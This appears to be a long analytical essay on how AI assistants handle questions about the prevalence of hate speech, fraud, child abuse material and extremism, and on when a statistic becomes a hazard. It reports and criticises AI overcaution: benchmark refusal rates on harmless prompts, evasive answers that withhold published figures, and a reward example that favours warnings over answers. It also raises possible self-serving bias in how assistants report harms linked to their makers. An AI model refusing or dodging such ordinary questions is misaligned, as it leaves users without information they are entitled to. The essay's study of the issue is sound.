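Assistants still refuse harmless questions much more often in some fields. In May, *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. On 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few prompts. On the full set, which also included riskier prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing, and Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6%. When the researchers framed the prompts differently, Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose to 86.7%. Refusal rates therefore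 depend not just on the subject but also on how cautious each developer is about biology and on details of wording that users are unlikely to think about.

None of these benchmarks appears to report separate results for questions about statistics. *RefusalBench* is about biology, and if the general sets include a few such questions among hundreds of others, their averages would not show how models handled them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) comes closer, with five "clearly safe educational queries" on each of ten subjects, including hate speech and fraud, but those queries could ask for definitions or history rather than statistics.

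The leading companies have released newer models since August, and most of these would probably answer a plain question about how common hate speech is on Facebook. Refusals seem more likely when the assistant runs on a small model, when a guardrail checks the request, or when the subject is child abuse, where developers have the strongest reasons to be cautious. Nobody has published a test that would confirm this.

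### What developers' rules say

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a description of the models' behaviour and partly a target for it.

OpenAI's rules for its models separate discussing a harmful subject from helping someone do harm. In a post about the early 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. It also wrote that a model should never provide, for example, detailed instructions for building a bomb.

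*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises how that version treated different kinds of content. The strictest category covered only sexual content involving minors. The assistant could not create such content or transform it, for instance by translating text the user had supplied. It could transform restricted content, such as hazardous information, if the user supplied it. An assistant that reports how many notifications NCMEC received last year neither creates nor transforms sexual content involving minors, so even the strictest rule gives it no reason to refuse.

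In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except in specific categories "that require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion helps as far as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous details. For a request about fraud, it might explain how a common scam works without supplying a script. Answering a question about the number of scams requires no dangerous details, so the full answer is safe.

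OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the changes in the version of 18 August 2026. One change clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies, for example, when a user asks why the amount of AI-generated abuse material has risen by 8,400%. That percentage is the rise in reports, not in material, so a good answer has to correct the question first. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is relevant when an assistant has no recent figure. Jordan cites the same version for the principle that a model should not refuse to give a cautious opinion because of the topic.

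Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, including generating CSAM, and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement. It also treats unnecessary refusals as having real downsides rather than being safe by default.

Refusing to say how common hate speech is on Facebook would be a mistake under either company's rules. The rules can't prevent that mistake by themselves, because a developer still has to turn them into training examples. A guardrail may also follow separate instructions, as Anthropic's biology classifier does. The company may therefore never have intended the refusal a user gets.

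### Answers that avoid the question

An assistant can also withhold a figure without refusing to answer. If a user asks how much hate speech there is on Facebook, the assistant might warn that hate speech causes serious harm and explain how to report it. It might reply that the amount is "hard to say", although Meta has published estimates. Or it might describe Facebook's rules on hate speech instead of giving a figure.

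Training can encourage such answers. Suppose the reward formula described earlier gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and the safety classifier wrongly objects to any answer that discusses hate speech in detail:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure and its source | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Gives a warning but no figure | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
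| Refuses | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The warning scores slightly higher. Training would then reduce outright refusals, and the developer's refusal rate would look excellent, but users still wouldn't get the number.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that some outright refusals cited laws, policies or safety, while others were very short and gave no explanation. The Board also warned that the reasons models give are not a reliable account of why they refused. A user who reads "I can't share that for safety reasons" therefore can't conclude that the figure is dangerous, or even that the model could have provided it.

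Researchers have tried to account for evasion in their scoring. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal as failures on harmless requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* has four labels, from full refusal to full compliance, but merges them into "refused" and "complied" for part of its analysis. A long, polite answer that leaves out the requested number could be labeled either way.

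The results of the largest study of evasion depend heavily on the person or software labelling the replies. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They separated hard moderation, meaning a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive replies, excessive disclaimers and missing information. For hate speech, they found hard moderation in 8.5% of replies and soft moderation in 52.5%.

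The tools the team used to detect soft moderation gave very different rates. Across all subjects, the rate was about 16% with Gemini and 17% with ChatGPT, but 54% with a classifier the team had trained. Two people checked over 12,000 of the labels and judged the team's classifier right 91% of the time.

That check depends on what counts as evasion. In one example, the user says that gay people are a burden to society, and the model strongly disagrees and gives its reasons. Lipphardt and colleagues count this as soft moderation because the model doesn't engage with the user's opinion, but many people would call it a direct reply.

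The classifier may also have learned to mistake sensitive subjects for evasion. Much of its training data came from replies to 102 unsafe prompts, used as examples of moderation, and replies to 102 bland ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. A classifier could do well on this data by judging replies by their subject, which is the same mistake that causes false refusals. It can't be relying on the subject alone, because it flagged only 13% of the replies from a model without safety training. But the 54% figure is too uncertain to use as the rate at which assistants dodge questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

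When an assistant is asked how common harmful content is, a judge can usually recognise a refusal from the reply alone, but has to know the evidence to recognise an evasive answer. For example, "It is hard to say" is evasive if the user asked about hate speech on Facebook, but accurate if they asked for the total amount of terrorist propaganda online.

| | A good estimate exists | No good estimate exists |
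|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a number | Useful, if the number is right | Probably made up |
| The assistant says "it is hard to say" | Evasive, or the model doesn't know the figure | Accurate |

A fair test would need some questions with published answers, so that a model couldn't get full marks by never giving a number, and some without, so that it couldn't improve its score by guessing every time. The researchers would also have to update the answers regularly, because an honest "it is hard to say" can become evasive when a new platform report or survey comes out.

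## The argument for separating knowledge from generation

An assistant that withholds a published figure needs a good reason. The argument that it rarely has one rests on four premises:

1. A total or a percentage gives almost no help to someone who wants to produce harmful content or find it.
2. People need such figures for policy, parenting, journalism and self-protection.
3. A model can hold a figure without being able to produce an example of what the figure counts.
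4. An honest assistant does not let the limits on what it may write colour its account of the world.

On this argument, the assistant should give the figure if one exists and otherwise say that it has none. The argument depends on the benefits of answering outweighing the harms, so it fails wherever an answer would be dangerous or useless. It also treats answering as the default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from the same position, describing the assistant as a tool for empowering people and stating that the company aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

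### When a statistic becomes directions

Learning that hate speech makes up 0.1% of Facebook views doesn't help anyone write it. But some questions about quantity have answers that people can act on. For example, a full answer to the question of which websites host the most child abuse images would be a list of addresses.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working fraud script would also be a data hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially effective way to do harm, even if it is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so someone who wants to do it may have to search for a long time to find one that works.

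A ranking can shorten that search a lot, but a national total doesn't shorten it at all. Suppose a swindler knows of 40 kinds of scam. Learning which two kinds banks stop least often would narrow his options to those two, while learning how much victims lost last year would not help him choose.

| Question | What a swindler gains from the answer |
|---|---|
| How much did people lose to fraud last year? | Nothing |
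| Which kinds of scam cost victims the most? | A hint about what pays, which he could get from the news |
| Which kinds do banks stop least often? | A shortlist |
| Which bank's checks miss a particular scam? | A method and a set of victims |

Potential victims need to know which scams are common and costly, so an assistant should answer the first two questions in full. It can answer the question about what banks miss in a way that mostly helps customers. For example, it could explain that banks have trouble stopping payments customers make willingly, then describe the warning signs. A swindler would learn little from this, because he already knows he has to persuade people to pay. The assistant should not identify a gap in a particular bank's checks.

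For child abuse material, the assistant has to stop much earlier. Childlight's *Into the Light Index 2026* (2026) reports that abuse images stay online for an average of 1.4 days after a report within the INHOPE network of hotlines, and for up to 41 days outside it. That compares an average with a maximum, so the typical gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, a legislator could use these figures to argue for joining the network, and an offender can't use them to find anything because they name no host. A list of the slowest hosts would lead offenders straight to images that are still online. An assistant should decline to name such sites whatever reason the user gives, and tell anyone who has come across one how to contact a hotline.

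Bostrom argues that a ranking can do harm even if all the facts in it are public, because further discussion makes an idea more prominent. An assistant that gathered scattered facts into a ranking would also be doing the adversary's search for them. A user can get the same result by asking about one platform at a time, so the assistant has to consider the combined effect of its answers in a conversation.

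Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. The paper catalogues possible harms but does not establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. It therefore gives an assistant no reason to avoid statistics in general, but it does help identify the risky ones, those that would help someone choose a place, a victim or a method.

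### What people believe without figures

People who lack figures still form beliefs about how common harmful behaviour is, and these can be far from the truth. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) told participants about an analysis that counted the Reddit accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. Across three studies with 1,090 people, the average guess was about 41% of accounts, while the analysis had found 3.1%. Participants in the first study also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with 8.5% in the research they had read about.

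The 3.1% of Reddit accounts wrote a third of all comments on the site, counting their harmless comments too. Participants in the first study guessed 38%, which was fairly close. Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice roughly how much these accounts write and mistake it for the number of people involved.

Part of the pattern arises because accounts that comment more have more chances to post something toxic. If every user's comments had a one in 1,000 chance of being toxic, 63% of accounts with 1,000 comments would have posted at least one toxic comment, compared with only 1% of accounts with ten comments. The accounts that count as toxic will tend to be the busiest ones, even if their owners are no ruder than anyone else. The participants' guesses are still wrong, but "toxic account" is a misleading name for someone who posted one toxic comment in 18 months.

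In the third study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 611 people either to guess the Reddit figure and then learn the real one, or to read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the real figure felt more positive, thought Americans were in slightly less moral decline, and were more likely to realise that other people also dislike harmful content. They were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. They had also read about two related studies, so the effects can't all be attributed to the Reddit figure.

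Policymakers need figures because police case files give an incomplete picture. Childlight's chief executive, Paul Stanfield, points out in the index that victims never report most child sexual abuse to the police. But fewer than a quarter of the 103 countries and territories in the latest edition have representative surveys that cover abuse both online and offline. An assistant can tell a legislator that these gaps exist, though it can't fill them.

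### Whether a figure can make harm seem normal

An accurate figure might still do damage if it persuades people that "everyone does it". Psychologists call such a belief about what people commonly do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what people approve of an injunctive norm. Bostrom calls the danger a norm hazard. Honest people do well in a society with little corruption but lose out in a very corrupt one, so true information about how many people take bribes could lead more people to take them.

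The best-known test took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing about a ton of fossilised wood a month. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and rotated four signs among the paths over five weekends.

| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
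| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 7.92% |

The sign about widespread theft did worst, but the numbers are small. Visitors took 19 of 240 pieces under that sign and 5 of 300 under the most effective one. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could easily be chance (p = 0.166). Every path had a sign, so the experiment can't show whether any message increased theft above its usual level. It is stronger evidence that a direct request works than that a statistic about theft leads people to steal.

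Experiments on bribery give mixed results. For *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) showed people in Lagos one of five messages about corruption and then had them play a game in which paying a bribe could win them real money. Some messages made people more willing to pay. The effect appeared mainly among those who already thought corruption was widespread.

*Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging* (Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the results from the original data, but found that the result about pessimists was unstable because it depended on where the researchers drew the line between pessimists and everyone else. Participants' belief that corruption was widespread already averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

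Erlich and Gans-Morse ran three experiments in Ukraine for *Can norm-based information campaigns reduce corruption?* (2025) and found no message that increased willingness to bribe. Erlich also co-wrote the critique of the Lagos study. Simple anti-corruption slogans slightly and briefly reduced willingness to bribe. Moral appeals combined with evidence that corruption was falling worked well, but only on people who believed the evidence, and about a quarter found such claims credible. Naming a source that users can check may therefore matter as much as giving the right number.

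The Lagos results also give little support for replacing a figure with a warning. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, three of the five messages encouraged bribery. Only one of those three described corruption as endemic. Another said that it was against religious teaching, and the third praised the government's success in controlling it. If these results carry over to online harm, an assistant that replaces the number with a moral lesson could also encourage the harm.

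*Normative Change and Culture of Hate* describes a more relevant experiment, in which participants in an online discussion were less likely to write hateful comments when researchers had deleted some of the earlier ones. This suggests that people take cues from the hate around them. But those participants read hateful comments in the same place where they were about to write their own, which is a much stronger cue than a percentage in reply to a question.

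The effect of a figure should also depend on what the person believed before. Someone who thinks 41% of Reddit users post toxic comments and then learns that 3% do has less reason to think such behaviour is normal. The risk of making behaviour seem normal is greater when people think it is rarer than it is. Figures for victims carry less of this risk. For example, the share of children who experienced online solicitation in a year, 6.7%, doesn't show how many people send such messages.

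### Whether a figure can alarm people

Large totals can frighten people even when the harm is a tiny part of what they see. Knowledge at Wharton's *What public discourse gets wrong about social media misinformation* gives an example from the 2016 US election. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans. Those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. An assistant that gives only the 126 million figure is accurate but misleads people about how common the posts were.

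Context about how far harmful content spreads can reduce alarm. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, researchers randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. Both articles cited the same worrying studies, but the balanced one added evidence that disinformation has limited reach. The alarming article raised people's sense of threat and their support for heavy restrictions on online speech, while the balanced one lowered their sense of threat. The effects were small, though participants read at most one short article.

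Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes a newer experiment, which Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett ran during the 2022 US midterm elections. Messages that called misinformation highly influential lowered people's satisfaction with democracy. Messages that put it in context by calling it relatively rare also lowered satisfaction, possibly because raising the subject was enough to do so.

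But those participants had not asked about misinformation. A user who asks an assistant how much hate speech is on Facebook is already thinking about it, and a refusal won't make them stop. They may even take it to mean that the true figure is too terrible to repeat. The evidence on alarm is therefore a good reason to give a percentage beside a large total and to avoid volunteering frightening statistics, but a weak reason to refuse a direct question.

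### Reporting a definition and applying it

In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, models that had almost lost the ability to write harmful answers could still explain why a request was harmful. The argument for answering doesn't depend on that result, or on the premise that the two abilities are separate. It depends only on the weaker claim that answering doesn't require producing an example. An assistant can state a fraud total without writing a fraud script, whether or not it is able to write one.

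A harder problem is whether a model trained on few examples can identify what a figure counts. Lee and colleagues' reanalysis of the Reddit data shows how much the share of "toxic" accounts can depend on the score at which a comment counts as toxic. The classifier's score estimates what share of people would find a comment severely toxic.

| Share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
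|---|---|
| 90% or more | 3.1% |
| 80% or more | 13.9% |
| 70% or more | 20.6% |
| 60% or more | 29.4% |
| 50% or more | 33.1% |

Estimates of how common toxic comments are differ by more than a factor of ten between the strictest and loosest definitions. A model can report this without having trained on any toxic comments, because the researchers have already applied the definitions. It only has to state the threshold used for each percentage.

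The model does need to recognise toxic language if the user has their own definition of it. Suppose a user asks how many people on Reddit are "really nasty" and gives two examples. The assistant has to judge which threshold the examples fit, and a heavily filtered model might choose the wrong one. It would be safer to give the range from 3% to 33% and explain what each end means.

If models are like people in this respect, more examples wouldn't necessarily give them better beliefs about prevalence. In Lee and colleagues' second study, 185 participants judged which of 20 Reddit comments the classifier would label severely toxic. Their average sensitivity score (d′) was 2.45 with almost no bias either way, which corresponds to getting roughly nine in ten right. Yet the same participants guessed that 45% of accounts had posted such comments, and all but eight overestimated.

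### Whose numbers the assistant repeats

Limits on what an assistant will write can distort its account of the world. It might describe every forbidden subject as a growing crisis because its training examples always paired the subject with a warning. It might also treat a harm as rare because its training data contained little of it. An honest assistant keeps its refusal to write something separate from any claim about how often other people write it.

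Separating knowledge from generation is harder when the developer has a stake in how common the harm appears to be. An AI company may prefer a low figure for AI-generated abuse material, because a high one makes its industry look reckless. A company that sells itself on safety, or that wants rules its rivals would struggle to meet, could prefer a high one. These incentives don't prove that any assistant is biased, or predict which way a bias would run. Refusing to answer wouldn't remove them, since silence would suit a company that wanted less attention on AI-made harm.

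Researchers could look for such a bias by asking two companies' assistants about harms linked to each company, using questions with known answers. They would record each error as positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate, then calculate:

own-company bias = (A's error on A + B's error on B − A's error on B − B's error on A) / 2

Here "A's error on B" means the average error of company A's assistant on questions about company B. If one company's figures are harder to estimate, or one assistant exaggerates everything, those effects cancel out. A negative result would mean the assistants underestimate harms linked to their own makers more than harms linked to the rival.

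Campaigning organisations have interests too, and an assistant can make their numbers seem more settled than they are. For example, if an assistant states Childlight's old estimate of more than 300 million child victims a year as plain fact, the user doesn't learn that the estimate came from a body that campaigns on the issue and has since changed its method.

Leaving the estimate out would be an overreaction. Campaigners often count things that companies and governments have not counted, and an interest in a subject doesn't make a figure wrong. Childlight changed its method, which lowered its figure for online solicitation. The assistant can say who made the estimate, what that organisation does and how it reached the number. It should treat companies' figures the same way, including its own developer's.

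### Three hard requests

"Are fraud losses in my country going up?" is a safe question but hard to answer accurately. The assistant should give several years of reported losses from the same organisation, along with victim survey results if the country has them. It should also adjust for inflation and population growth. If reported losses rose by 25% while prices rose by 3% and the population by 1%, the real rise per person was 1.25 / (1.03 × 1.01) − 1, or about 20%.

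A few large cases can also raise a total substantially. If losses rose from $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion and one company lost $200 million to a single fake invoice scheme, that case accounts for 40% of the increase. The assistant should mention such a case if the source does. It should not give a precise total for unreported losses unless someone has estimated one, and it does not need to discuss which scams get past bank checks.

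The question "Which platforms have the most extremist recruitment?" is harder because it can't be answered from the available counts, and a true answer could help a recruiter. A comparison of two invented platforms shows why removal counts are not enough to tell which platform has more recruitment.

| | Large platform | Small platform |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Recruitment posts removed | 100,000 | 5,000 |
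| Removals per million users | 100 | 500 |
| Share of recruitment posts caught | 90% | 10% |
| Recruitment posts still online | About 11,000 | 45,000 |

The large platform removed 20 times as many posts, but the small one has four times as many still online. Outsiders seldom know what share of posts a platform catches, so they can't calculate how many remain online. An assistant should therefore say that it knows of no reliable ranking, give the enforcement counts that large platforms publish, and explain that a high count may result from more recruitment or better detection.

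The assistant should leave out the names of channels and groups, and lists of small platforms that rarely remove anything. A recruiter could use such a list to choose where to post, and a person drawn to the movement could use it to find a way to join. But if a parent asks about an app that their child already uses, the assistant can describe what is publicly known about that app and what recruitment tends to look like, because the answer doesn't direct the parent to any new platform or group. If the user then asks about twenty more apps, the assistant should stop comparing them and ask what the user is trying to find out.

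An assistant asked "How much of your training data was child abuse material?" might answer "none" to reassure the user. It can't know that, because it can't inspect its own training data. Even if the developer checked a random million files and found no abuse images, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, by the rule for empty samples described earlier. In a collection of a billion files, that would be 3,000 images.

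The assistant should report what its developer has disclosed, and say so if the developer has published no amount. It could mention that Amazon confirmed 4,376 abuse images in scans of its training data in 2025, provided it adds that this is another company's figure and a count rather than a share of the data. It should leave out the addresses of datasets known to contain abuse images and any advice on altering a picture to avoid a match, because neither would help the user judge the developer.

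### What a good answer contains

A good answer about prevalence has five parts, though a single sentence can often cover several of them.

- What was counted: views, posts, accounts, victims, complaints or money, and as a share of what.
- Who counted it, including any interest that the organisation has in the result.
- The period the figure covers, which may be much earlier than the date of the report.
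- A range, taken from the source if it gives one. If the assistant made the estimate itself, it should say so.
- The likely direction of error, with the reason.

Assistants may be most likely to omit whether a figure is too high or too low, because few sources state this beside the headline number. But the direction of an error is often easier to work out than its size. For example, a total of fraud complaints usually understates the amount of fraud.

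The level and the trend can be wrong in opposite directions, so the assistant may need to comment on each. In the example below, a user has asked how much people lose to fraud and whether the problem is getting worse. The answer uses invented figures for an unnamed country.

> People reported losing $2.5 billion to fraud in 2025, up 25% from $2.0 billion in 2024, according to the national complaints centre. The real total is probably higher, because many victims never complain. The 25% rise may overstate the trend, because the centre launched a reporting app in early 2025 and complaints also rose by 25%. A government survey found that 6.0% of adults lost money to fraud in 2025, with a likely range of 5.5% to 6.5%. The 2024 figure was 6.1%, so there's no clear sign that more people are being cheated. I don't have figures for 2026.

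The answer is about a hundred words long and contains nothing a scammer could use. If a user wants a single sentence, the assistant could say, "Reported losses rose by a quarter in 2025, but a government survey found that about the same share of adults lost money as the year before."
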